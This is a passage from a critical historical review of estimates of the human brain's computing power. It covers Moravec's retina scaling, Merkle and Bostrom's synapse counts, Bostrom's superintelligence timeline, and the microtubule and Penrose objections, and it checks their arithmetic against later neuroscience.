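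Hanson also asked about the examples. Chess, speech and image recognition had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to limit them. They had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. Moravec called it a "giant mistake" to try to reach intelligence by skimming off conscious thought, since most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply those terabytes, Moravec did not answer directly, but he conceded a good part of Hanson's point. He said that bigger systems would need much more data gathering and experiment than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a robot industry would pay for it.

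### What the retina includes

Another reader, Paul Hughes, argued that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored microtubules, the protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. If microtubules took part in computing, the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, saw no evidence for the idea and noted that all cells with a nucleus have microtubules, not just neurons.

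Moravec's calculation starts with what the whole retina achieves, so if microtubules help it to detect edges, the figure of 1,000 MIPS already includes their contribution. This is an advantage over counting synapses, which requires deciding in advance which parts matter. But his estimate for the whole brain accounts only for mechanisms that the retina uses about as heavily as the rest of the brain does.

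Moravec accepted that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters greatly for survival, so evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it. His estimate for the brain would then be too high. But evolution has more freedom with tissue that does not have to be transparent, and may have made it more efficient, in which case the estimate would be too low.

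Sandberg was inclined to think Moravec's figure was too low, because the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and the retina is a flat sheet. He made a rough estimate from about 10^8 cortical columns, treating each group of around 100 neurons as a single unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 spikes per second they carry 10^16 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10^16 instructions per second (10^10 MIPS), a hundred times Moravec's figure. Most of the difference comes from the firing rate. With the limit of 3.1 spikes per second that Sandberg later derived from the brain's energy use, his method gives about 3 × 10^14 instructions per second, only three times Moravec's figure.

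Moravec disliked counting switching events, because two circuits can reach the same result with very different numbers of them. He wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

### Later models of the retina

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology who studies the retina, gave some support to Moravec's approach in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He did not consider the retina particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. He said it probably has a hundred types of cell, whereas Moravec had described five, and that it uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the computing power needed to simulate the brain, although he had not done the calculation.

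He also said that a model can predict the spikes that the retina sends down the optic nerve while treating each neuron as a single point and ignoring its shape. Such models explain about 80% of the variation in the retina's response to natural scenes. A model of the whole retina would need at most one point neuron per cell, and probably fewer, because many cells behave in regular ways that a program can handle together. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus, who also models the retina, similarly estimated that a model needs about one unit for each interneuron (a cell that connects other neurons), or one for every two or three. He did not think that it had to include dendrites or ion channels.

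These models are far simpler than the 500 equations per cell that Stevens wanted to solve in 1985, but they still need much more computing than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith estimates that running a fairly simple spiking model of every neuron in the brain takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^4 for each of 100 billion neurons. At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the retina's 100 million neurons would take 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousand times Moravec's figure if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. Scaling the retina figure up by volume would give 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

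A thousandfold increase is probably too large. It assumes that the program updates every cell about a thousand times per second, while Meister puts the retina's immediate response at around ten milliseconds. Updating a hundred times per second would cut the computation tenfold, and treating regular groups of cells together would cut it further. But a hundred updates per second is still ten times Moravec's rate of ten images per second, so 1,000 MIPS looks low for a program that has to reproduce the signals in the optic nerve, though it may be enough for a robot that only has to see.

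Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, because it is unclear how much computing power it would take to fully replace a retina and how closely the rest of the brain resembles one. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher figures, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

Learning is one clear difference between the retina and the brain. The retina adapts to changes in light, which Meister says a model with three variables can capture about 80% correctly, but researchers who looked for anything like image storage in it found none. *Early retirement* mentions this among its reservations about Moravec's figure, then treats 10^14 operations per second as an upper bound and suggests a range of 10^13 to 10^14. But the retina's lack of learning is a reason for a higher estimate, since scaling up from the retina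 leaves out the computation the brain needs to learn. Carlsmith found that the learning methods common in AI roughly double the computation needed to run a network, and that one more elaborate model of synapses might multiply it by 2 to 30.

Meister expected a lower figure mainly because a machine need not copy the brain's methods. Synapses are noisy, so the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity, which a silicon chip does not need to do.

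## Bostrom's range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations, 1997 to 2008

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, gave two figures for the brain because he did not know how closely a machine would have to copy it. A computer would need about 10^14 operations per second if programmers could replace whole groups of neurons with efficient code, and about 10^17 if they had to simulate each neuron. He used the figures to argue that superintelligence might arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

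### Five bits per signal

For the upper figure Bostrom used the counting method:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second.

Bostrom rounded the result down by a factor of 2.5 to 10^17 ops and changed the unit from bits to operations without explanation. The two units are not interchangeable, since a processor that adds two 32-bit numbers takes in 64 bits in a single instruction. In 1976 Moravec had put his PDP-10 at 8.5 bits per instruction, and at that rate Bostrom's unrounded total would be about 3 × 10^16 instructions per second.

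Bostrom introduced the five bits with the word "say" and gave no reason for them. Five bits can distinguish 32 possibilities, but a nerve impulse either happens or doesn't, so the remaining information would have to come from something else, such as the impulse's exact timing. The formula also counts each message 5,000 times, because a neuron sends the same impulse to all its synapses. Counted once per neuron, the total is 5 × 10^13 bits per second, close to the 4 × 10^13 that Moravec got from neuron states in 1976. Multiplying by the number of synapses makes sense as a measure of work, because a simulation has to apply each synapse's own strength, but then the natural unit is one or a few operations per arriving signal.

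Merkle had used the same method eight years earlier and got 10^16.

| Input | Merkle, 1989 | Bostrom, 1997 | Effect on Bostrom's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | Half |
| Signals per synapse per second | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| Counted for each signal | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Total | 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 25 times |

The published figures differ by a factor of exactly ten, which makes it look as if only the firing rate had changed. That rate is the most uncertain input. Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second and allows that it might be nearer 10, but he really doubts that it is 100.

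### Is the cortex more redundant than the retina?

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because noise often forces large pools of neurons to fire together to send one signal.

Bostrom took his lower figure, 10^14, from Moravec's retina scaling. He describes this as scaling by the number of neurons, but Moravec had scaled by volume. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12, which the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 already exceeded.

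Bostrom attributed the thousandfold gap between his two figures to redundancy. Moravec's figure would be too low for the rest of the brain if the retina were unusually redundant, but Bostrom saw no reason to think it was. He expected the retina to be less redundant than the rest of the brain, because finding edges is simpler than thinking, so evolution and individual learning had presumably optimized it more.

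For vision, later evidence gives his ranking some support. Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist, had argued since the 1950s that the senses recode their messages to remove redundancy, which is signalling capacity that goes unused because some signals can be predicted from others. He changed his mind in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001). The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has around a billion neurons. Barlow concluded that redundancy must increase between the nerves and the cortex, because the cortex cannot receive more information about an image than the nerves deliver.

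But the extra neurons may be useful. Barlow points out that a brain has to estimate how often things happen, which is hard when the same neurons help represent many different things. Ten neurons that are either on or off can label 1,000 events. In the simpler of two models that he studied with a colleague, the brain would need about 1,000 neurons to count reliably how often each event occurs. A computer can do the same job by storing 1,000 totals and changing one at a time. Bostrom could therefore be right that a program would need much less activity than the cortex, even if the cortex wastes none of it.

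His reason for the ranking looks weaker, because the retina's output is itself quite redundant. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, recorded from ganglion cells in salamander retinas shown film clips of natural scenes. They estimated that a typical cell shared information with more than a hundred neighbours, and that together the cells represented visual information about ten times over. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, also found redundancy in retinal output.

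Research on hearing provides evidence against Bostrom's ranking. *Efficient Coding and Statistically Optimal Weighting of Covariance among Acoustic Attributes* describes experiments in which Chechik and colleagues played bird calls to cats. Neurons in the auditory cortex shared less information with each other than neurons in the inferior colliculus, an earlier stage in the midbrain. These results don't show how redundant each region is as a whole, because small overlaps can add up across many cells. In the salamander retina, cells with a significant overlap shared only about 7 to 14% of their information on average, depending on distance, yet the total redundancy was tenfold.

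Bostrom may well be right about the ranking, but redundancy probably explains much less of the thousandfold gap than he thought. If each synapse carries one signal per second, roughly the rate implied by later estimates of the brain's energy budget, and each signal counts as one operation, his formula gives 5 × 10^14 operations per second, only five times Moravec's figure.

### The timing of signals

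In a note, Bostrom considered whether his upper figure was too low, because the exact timing of a neuron's inputs can affect whether it fires. His calculation assumed a resolution of 10 milliseconds, which matches 100 signals per second. He thought 1 millisecond would be fine enough for all but a few special tasks, such as locating sounds with two ears. At that resolution, an unoptimized simulation would need ten times as many operations, or about 10^18. He did not raise his estimate because he thought the other numbers in his calculation were too high.

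The factor of ten applies only if the program updates every synapse at every step. A program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Carlsmith cites C2, a cortex simulator that updates neurons on a regular clock and synapses only when signals arrive. At 1-millisecond steps, 10^11 neurons need 10^14 updates per second, far fewer than the 5 × 10^16 signals in Bostrom's calculation.

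Carlsmith also notes that neurons in owls can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, which fits Bostrom's exception for hearing. He thinks such cases may be too rare to change the total much, but the estimate could rise a great deal if the whole brain needed that kind of precision.

Bostrom also checked memory, using the same rule as Moravec of one byte for each operation per second. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 5 × 10^14 synapses need 5 × 10^14 bytes. Under the rule, a computer fast enough for his upper figure would have far more memory than that, but one running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would have only a fifth of it. Bostrom expected programmers who could simplify groups of a thousand neurons to save at least a factor of ten in memory too, so he treated speed as the main constraint.

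### From the range to the dates

Bostrom started from 1.5 × 10^12 ops in December 1997 and assumed speed would double every 12 or 18 months. The table gives the resulting dates for his two published figures and the unrounded upper figure.

| Speed needed (ops) | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Dates Bostrom gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
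| 10^17, as printed | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | |
| 2.5 × 10^17, unrounded | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom seems to have calculated his later dates before rounding, because they match the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17. Repeating the calculation with the published 10^17 gives dates one or two years too early. His date of 2008 is a year later than the formula gives, but the difference hardly matters in a forecast of this kind.

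The assumption about Moore's law matters more. Bostrom thought the law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012, and both dates for his upper figure fall after that. Forecasts beyond 2012 would have to rely on what was physically possible, which would not show when anyone would build it. He defended the extrapolation by listing technologies under development, such as chips with more layers and new materials, and by pointing out that computing had moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without breaking the trend.

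Extra money would not have brought the dates forward much. The US government had ordered a 3 × 10^12 ops computer for $94 million, and it would be only twice as fast as the fastest existing machine. Bostrom also knew of a project that hoped to get 10^13 ops from the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers. Starting from that figure would have made every date three or four years earlier, but he left it out and treated such networks as another reason to expect growth to continue.

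These dates are for the world's fastest computer. Bostrom allowed another decade for AI laboratories to get a comparable one, which puts the slowest case at 2034, just after the first third of the century. That date also assumes that the software is ready.

### Learning rules and fifteen years of neuroscience

For the software, Bostrom preferred to give a network of artificial neurons the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, and then let it learn as a child does. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply the experience. He did not expect people to write the software by hand, and he doubted that CYC, a project whose staff had spent over a decade entering facts and rules of thumb into a computer, would convince sceptics.

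Most artificial neural networks of the time learned by backpropagation, in which a program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Bostrom thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that detailed corrections would be hard to supply outside narrow tasks. Researchers have since used backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together and doesn't require right answers. He thought it would probably need to be combined with rewards or with rules not yet discovered, but guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

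The starting structure worried Bostrom more. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out a vast number of circuits. He argued that this was unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species. Bostrom further argued that the human brain outgrew those of other apes too quickly for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into it.

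Moravec made an observation that supports the same conclusion. The human genome has only a few billion bits, far fewer than one for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, so it cannot specify each connection between them. Still, a few billion bits is several hundred megabytes, which leaves room for a lot of inborn design.

One objection is that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but lack human language and abstract thought. Bostrom replied that a simple difference might explain this, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and a small difference that nobody has identified could take a long time to find. Similarly, the experiments on ferrets and blind readers suggest that much of the cortex uses one learning method, but they don't show what that method is.

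Bostrom made "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, or by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough of the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer, which would not require a complete understanding of the brain. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that better instruments were on the way.

This guess fits awkwardly with his earliest hardware dates. A computer of 10^14 ops, expected between 2004 and 2008, would be enough only if programmers already knew how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient code. Bostrom wrote that this knowledge might be available by then and referred readers to his section on software, where he gives 2012. He also conceded that people might learn to simplify the groups only after building a whole artificial brain. In that case the first artificial brain would need a computer near his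 upper figure of 10^17 ops, and 2004 would be a poor guide to when it could exist.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after a machine reached human level. Even without better software, a computer twice as fast would run the same mind at twice the speed. Machines could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and could help design their successors.

### What Bostrom changed in the paper

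Version 1.1 of the paper (Bostrom 1997), dated 10 December, already has the same range, dates and fifteen-year guess. Bostrom revised the text in October 1998, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted the paper in 2006.

Bostrom was more cautious about learning in the revised text. He had originally called the Hebbian rule "perfectly scaleable", because each change to a connection involves only two neurons, but in the revision he wrote only that it might scale better than backpropagation. In the note on timing, he had originally written that a tenfold increase in the upper figure would add three years to the forecast. That is right only if speed doubles every 12 months, and he corrected it to three to five years.

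Bostrom became less cautious about the range. In 1997 he described it as the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, and wrote that "we cannot even be 100% sure" that the true value lay within it. In the revised conclusion he wrote that human-level intelligence "probably" requires between 10^14 and 10^17 ops. This is a larger claim, because a machine might reach human-level intelligence without simulating a brain, and neither of his calculations gives the minimum computing power for doing so.

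Bostrom also removed some of the more speculative material from the early version, including a prediction that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superior intelligence and a reference to Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who thought a dispute over whether to build superintelligent machines might cause a major war.

### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to report on progress. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a computer of 10^13 ops for 2000, which roughly fits a doubling time of 12 months. In August 2000 he reported that IBM was working on Blue Gene, a computer of over 10^15 ops expected around 2005, which would have meant a doubling about every ten months. Blue Gene was to get its speed from a huge number of processors rather than much faster ones, and he took this as another reason to measure progress by computing power per dollar.

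By Bostrom's third postscript, in October 2005, the fastest computer ran at 2.6 × 10^14 ops, above Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. He added that an estimate based on early auditory processing agreed with Moravec's. This would be useful support from a second sense, but he gave neither a source nor the calculation.

The same postscript contains a much higher figure. In May 2005 IBM and the Brain Mind Institute in Switzerland had started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of cortex with 10,000 neurons, including their shapes and ion channels. The simulation was meant to run in real time on a computer of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 at this level of detail, but his own count of 10^11 neurons gives ten times more:

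(10^11 neurons / 10^4 neurons) × 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

He may have counted only the neurons of the cortex, which number 10 to 20 billion according to Carlsmith's sources, or he may have made a tenfold error. Either way, Blue Brain allowed about 2 billion operations per second for each neuron, compared with 2.5 million in Bostrom's upper estimate and 1,000 in Moravec's.

Bostrom wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would provide hard evidence of an upper limit on the computing power needed for human intelligence. To provide that evidence, the simulated column would have to do what a real one does, which is harder to check than whether its neurons fire realistically. The project's figure was the speed of the computer it planned to use, and a simpler model might have done the same job on a slower computer.

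In the last postscript, dated 12 March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had deliberately written of the "case" for superintelligence within the first third of the century, because there was also a case against it. Overall, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%, though he still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

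## What the authors assumed in common, and who disputed it at the time

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec, Merkle, Bostrom and Sandberg made eleven estimates of the brain's computing power, one of which covered only the visual system.

| Year | Author | Method | Inputs | Result per second | One operation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | Switching events | Not given in his later account | 10^12 | One switching event |
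| 1976 | Moravec | Picture operators (vision only) | 1,000 operators, 10 images per second, a million pixels | 10^11 to 1.6 × 10^12 | One PDP-10 instruction |
| 1976 | Moravec | Neuron states | 40 billion neurons, 1,000 changes per second | 4 × 10^13 | One bit of change |
| 1988 | Moravec | Retina scaling | 10^9 for the retina × 10,000 | 10^13 | One step of a vision program |
| 1989 | Merkle | Counting | 10^15 synapses × 10 signals | 10^16 | One signal at one synapse |
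| 1989 | Merkle | Retina scaling | 10^10 for the retina × 100 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^14 | One analog addition |
| 1989 | Merkle | Energy | 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules | At most 2 × 10^15 | One impulse travelling a millimetre |
| 1997 | Moravec | Retina scaling | 10^9 for the retina × 100,000 | 10^14 | One computer instruction |
| 1997 | Bostrom | Counting | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals × 5 bits | 10^17 | One bit of a signal |
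| 1997 | Bostrom | Retina scaling | Moravec's result | 10^14 | One computer instruction |
| 1998 | Sandberg | Counting | 10^14 links between cortical columns × 100 signals | 10^16 | One signal on one link |

The figures fall into two groups, seven at 10^14 or below and four at 2 × 10^15 or above. Within each group they agree fairly well, but much of that agreement comes from shared sources.

### Who took what from whom

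Five of the seven lower figures are Moravec's, and a sixth is Bostrom's copy of the latest of those five, so quoting 10^14 from both men counts one estimate twice. Bostrom introduces the method as a calculation about "some part of the cortex", but his lower figure is based on the retina, which lies outside the cortex, and includes no data about the cortex.

The remaining lower figure is Merkle's retina estimate. Merkle referred readers to *Mind Children* for a more detailed treatment of the method, but he got his inputs from Tom Binford, so he wasn't simply repeating Moravec. Still, Binford worked at Stanford, where Moravec had trained in the same field. Binford and Moravec both estimated that one detection takes about 100 steps, and they may well have had similar programs in mind. Merkle's result is a partial check on Moravec's figure for the retina, but not on the extrapolation from the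 retina to the brain.

Three of the four higher figures come from counting signals. Bostrom and Sandberg both assumed 100 signals per second, ten times the rate that Merkle took from a textbook. Bostrom thanks Sandberg, Hanson and three other people for their comments, and Sandberg and Hanson also commented on Moravec's paper. It is unclear whether Bostrom or Sandberg got the rate from the other. All three counts are too high by later estimates of firing rates.

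Merkle's energy limit is the best check in the table because it shares no inputs with his synapse count and comes within a factor of five of it. The comparison still depends on his guess of one synapse per millimetre, and it tests only the number of nerve events, not how much computing each one represents.

Counting and retina scaling share little beyond the number of neurons, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between estimates made the same way. But their results differ by a factor of a thousand, both in Merkle's article (10^16 from counting and 10^13 from the middle of his retina range) and in Bostrom's paper (10^17 from counting and 10^14 from the retina). The estimates therefore agree mainly where they share sources or methods.

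The same few works were also used to answer doubters. In late 1998 Joe Dees objected on the Extropy Institute's mailing list that a brain already fits over 30 billion neurons, each with up to 40,000 connections, into about three and a half pounds, so shrinking it further would be daunting. Joe Jenkins replied that he could not improve on Drexler's case, linked to chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, and asked which parts of the argument were flawed. His reply was fair for a mailing list, but it added nothing to what Drexler had written twelve years earlier.

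### What the estimates take for granted

The counting and energy methods measure the brain's computing by the signals between neurons. If neurons also compute internally, these methods miss that computation and their estimates are too low. Retina scaling is less prone to this error because it starts from what the retina achieves.

All the writers left out chemistry. Bostrom conceded in a note that neurons can communicate to a limited extent without synapses, and that the brain needs the right balance of neurotransmitters to work. He thought this balance carried very little information compared with the pattern of synapses. A rough calculation supports him, but only for chemicals that spread slowly over many cells. If a simulation tracked a hundred such chemicals in every cubic millimetre of the brain and updated them ten times per second, it would make 1.5 billion updates per second, a tiny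 fraction of Moravec's 10^14. The calculation doesn't cover reactions inside a single cell, which can be much faster and more numerous.

Each method also uses an average neuron or piece of tissue to represent the whole brain. This does no harm in a count of signals if the average is right, but it matters more when the average comes from one region. According to Carlsmith's sources, the cortex has only 10 to 20 billion of the brain's neurons, so an estimate that multiplies the figure for a typical cortical neuron by 100 billion applies it mostly to cells outside the cortex. Bostrom expected programmers to replace neurons with "simple standardized elements" and called this a good bet.

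He could make that bet because he assumed a machine only has to match what the brain does. He wrote that neuroscientists can use any amount of computing on a single cell, but a builder needs only the features of the cell's response that affect the performance of the whole network. Moravec applied the same principle to groups of a thousand neurons. The assumption lowers the estimate, but nobody knew by how much because nobody knew which features could be left out.

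Most of these writers also assumed that computer speed was the main constraint on AI and that software would follow. This assumption affects their forecast dates but not their estimates of the brain's computing power. Bostrom blamed slow computers for the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and his evidence was a long quotation from Moravec's account of AI funding. McCarthy had already rejected the assumption in 1976.

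The estimates describe a mature brain in operation and leave out the computing that gave it its abilities. Twenty years of development at 10^14 operations per second takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, and each failed design whose fault appears only at maturity takes as many again. Moravec's figure of 10^14 also leaves out the 10^18 experiments he allowed for evolution.

Moravec's answer on learning was that manufacturers would train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into every robot they sold. A robot with 10^14 instructions per second would then need a factory computer with 10^17. This requirement hardly affects his forecast, because he was predicting when cheap computers would match the brain, and the best supercomputers of 1998 were already several thousand times as fast as a personal computer.

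It is a bigger problem for Bostrom, whose dates are for the fastest computer in the world, because no larger machine would exist to train the AI running on it. If the AI learned at a child's pace from 2004, it would reach an adult's level in 2024. Its owners could keep moving it to faster hardware, and if speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, it would get through twenty years of experience in four or five years. But Bostrom wanted it to learn partly from human adults, who would not be speeding up.

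### Vinge's three camps

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, relied on the same hardware trend and cited *Mind Children* for it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would create greater-than-human intelligence, which would quickly design still better minds. Vinge said he would be surprised if that intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. If computers had to be a thousand times more powerful, that would add 10 to 15 years at the doubling times Bostrom used.

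Vinge also considered how he might be wrong, and described a dispute at a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in non-biological hardware, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

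Vinge learned this from a personal communication and did not hold the third view himself. The majority's support for Moravec may not have been independent of him, since he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines that year. The first two camps were also closer than they sound, because making up a factor of a thousand would take 10 to 15 years, which falls within the majority's range.

The third camp's claim implies that the brain performs roughly 10^21 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude more than the fastest computer of 1992. That computer's speed, around 10^11 operations per second, is extrapolated back from the December 1997 supercomputer Bostrom cited, using his doubling times. The figure for the brain works out to 10^10 operations per second for each neuron, whereas Moravec later estimated 1,000.

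Vinge thought that if computers were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, the singularity might never come. He argued that chips would become too complicated for people to design without more intelligent machines to help them, so progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. If the trend continued instead, hardware would match the brain after about 33 doublings, between 2025 and 2042.

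Vinge cited two sources for the claim about neurons: a 1989 article by Michael Conrad and colleagues on building an artificial brain, and a 1991 chapter by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues on computing in the internal skeleton of cells. The version of his *Technological Singularity* (1993) in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* omits both references.

### Computing inside the cell

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, used simulations by Rasmussen's group to support a much larger figure. The group simulated microtubules, which are tubes about 25 nanometres across with walls made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the model, each tubulin switches between two shapes, and the electrical influence of its six neighbours determines which one it takes next. Patterns of the two shapes move along the tube and interact, much as they do in a computer program that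 updates a grid of cells by a fixed rule.

Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules*, multiplied the number of tubulins in a neuron by a switching time of one nanosecond:

10^7 tubulins × 10^9 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron.

For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^27 operations per second, ten trillion times Moravec's 10^14. A single neuron would do as much as Merkle's highest figure for the whole brain.

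For comparison, Hameroff gave a conventional estimate of 10^17 operations per second, based on 1,000 synapses per neuron switching 1,000 times per second, and cited Moravec as an example of this approach. But Moravec's figure in *Mind Children* was 10^13, which he derived from the retina without counting synapses.

Hameroff repeated the total of 10^27 in KurzweilAI's *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001), where he said that treating neurons as simple switches was an insult to them. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) reviewed their theory. A post in the online discussion *Scott Aaronson takes down Roger Penrose’s nonsense* quotes the new calculation.

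| Year | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per neuron per second | Conventional figure for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 2001 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^18 |
| 2014 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^16 |

By 2014 the estimated number of tubulins per neuron had risen a hundredfold and the estimated switching rate had fallen a hundredfold, so the result per neuron stayed the same. Both changes may have been justified, but estimates that can change this much are a weak basis for the total. The simulations show what tubulins could compute if they switched according to the modellers' rule, but not whether real tubulins do.

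Hameroff offered *Paramecium* as evidence that cells compute internally. This single-celled organism has no synapses, yet it swims, avoids obstacles, and finds food and mates. It clearly processes some information, but a short program could probably steer a simulated one around obstacles, and 10^16 operations per second seems far more than it would need. Other cells contain microtubules too, so if every tubulin computes, the liver must also do a great deal of computing. Hameroff thought the presence of microtubules in other cells supported his view, while Duch had taken it as a reason for doubt.

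Energy is a further difficulty. If each of 10^27 switches per second erased one bit, the brain would need at least 3 megawatts, given Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. It uses about 25 watts. Switching that never erases information could avoid this limit, but a tubulin whose next shape depends on its neighbours will usually lose some information, because different patterns can lead to the same next pattern. The figure of 10^21 suggested by Vinge's third camp would need only about 3 watts, so this argument does not rule it out.

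Bostrom mentioned the proposal that microtubules use quantum states for thinking, called it implausible, and assumed for the rest of his paper that quantum effects don't matter at the level he wanted to model. Moravec had a better defence, because his method already covers whatever tubulins contribute in the retina. To raise Moravec's estimate, Hameroff would have needed to name something brains do that only so much internal computing could explain.

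### Penrose's objection to any number at all

Hameroff's own candidate was consciousness, but he did not think 10^27 operations would explain it. He wrote that even a vast increase in computing would not be enough by itself, and turned to a theory he had developed with the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose and set out with him in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*.

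According to the theory, many tubulins enter a quantum state in which each has both shapes at once. The state lasts for a time T and then collapses into definite shapes, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. The time depends on the gravitational energy E of the tubulins involved:

E = ħ / T,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, Hameroff calculated that about 2 × 10^10 tubulins must take part. If a tenth of the tubulins in each neuron do so, that means 20,000 neurons. Penrose held that no computer program can work out which shapes result. If he is right, estimating the brain in operations per second is a mistake from the start, because no number of operations would suffice.

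Penrose's main reason came from logic, and Moravec (1995) answered it in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, a review of Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose imagined a society of robots with a procedure for certifying mathematical proofs that never makes a mistake. For any such procedure, a mathematician can construct a statement that amounts to "this procedure cannot certify this statement". If the procedure certified the statement, the statement would be false, and the procedure would have made a mistake. So the procedure cannot certify it, and the statement is true. People can see that it is true, so Penrose concluded that human understanding goes beyond any procedure.

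Moravec wrote his reply as a conversation between Penrose and a robot. The robot points out that it can easily certify the statement by using a different procedure from its society's. It then offers Penrose the statement "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that this is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake. Penrose objects that this is just the old liar paradox in sloppy English.

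Moravec's better argument is that Penrose's reasoning applies only to a procedure that never errs, and useful reasoners may not be like that. In the 1950s Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry. Before trying to prove a proposition, the program checked it numerically in a diagram. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lines come out unequal, so the diagrams could contradict the axioms, but using them made the program much more powerful. Human intuition could work in a similar way. Moravec also argued that a program built up over decades of machine learning would be too large for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody could be sure that it never errs, or that the statement constructed from it is true.

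Other critics disputed both parts of the theory. Psychology Wiki reports that Solomon Feferman, a mathematician at Stanford, disputed the logical argument in 1995, and that the physicist Max Tegmark published a calculation against the microtubule hypothesis in *Physical Review E*. Tegmark argued that quantum states in a warm brain would break down far too quickly to affect how neurons fire. His argument counts against the quantum theory, but not against Hameroff's figure of 10^27, which assumes ordinary switching.

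Readers of sci.nanotech had taken up Penrose's views years earlier, after he reviewed *Mind Children*. In *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* (1990), Alan Lovejoy asked why engineers could not build artificial brains with whatever mechanism natural ones use. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge gave much the same answer and thought the extra research might take decades. The group's moderator pointed out that Penrose had already allowed for this, since his claim was about existing kinds of computer and he accepted that people might build artificial minds once they discovered the phenomenon he had in mind.

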